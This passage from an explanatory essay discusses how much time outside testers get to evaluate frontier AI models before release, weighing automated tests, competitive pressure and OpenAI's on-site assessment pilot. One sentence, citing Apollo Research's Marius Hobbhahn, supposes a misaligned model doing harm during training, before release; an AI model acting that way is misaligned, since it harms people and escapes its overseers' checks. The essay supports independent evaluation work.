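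The argument is convincing for small updates, because without automated tests most versions would get no testing. A developer that updated a model every two weeks would need 26 expert studies a year, costing $5.2 million at the invented prices above. An eight-week laboratory trial would still be running when the next three updates came out.

The argument is weaker for major releases, because the developer chooses the date. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI also says that pausing puts it at a competitive disadvantage and that it often doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A shared rule could remove some of that pressure. Competition therefore explains short testing of major models better than any technical limit does.

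In July 2026, outside testers complained to Axios that they got only days with a model. These testers have little influence over the timetable. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers had access to versions of it for several months, as the company reported in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The two groups did different work, so the difference in access doesn't prove that testing time has fallen across the field.

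When time is short, expert work probably suffers first. An evaluator with enough computing power can run many automated tests at once overnight. Experts need time to get access, think of scenarios, try them and compare their conclusions. A trial with members of the public can't fit into a few days. Limits on how many queries testers can send also slow the automated tests, which leaves less time for experts to follow up a worrying score.

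Chan attributes the short windows and limited access to testing being voluntary, since testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. Even under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to independent capability tests only if it thinks a release warrants deeper study, and then only "when available and feasible".

Starting earlier would give experts more time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside tests should happen during training, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. The *Preparedness Framework* allows for this when OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk during development. Early results can go out of date as training continues, but experts could design their scenarios on an early version and use the final days to repeat the most worrying ones.

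In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which outside assessors work on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. Working on site could give them longer and better access than a shared connection a few days before release. But the pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so it may not give experts more time to test for dangerous abilities.
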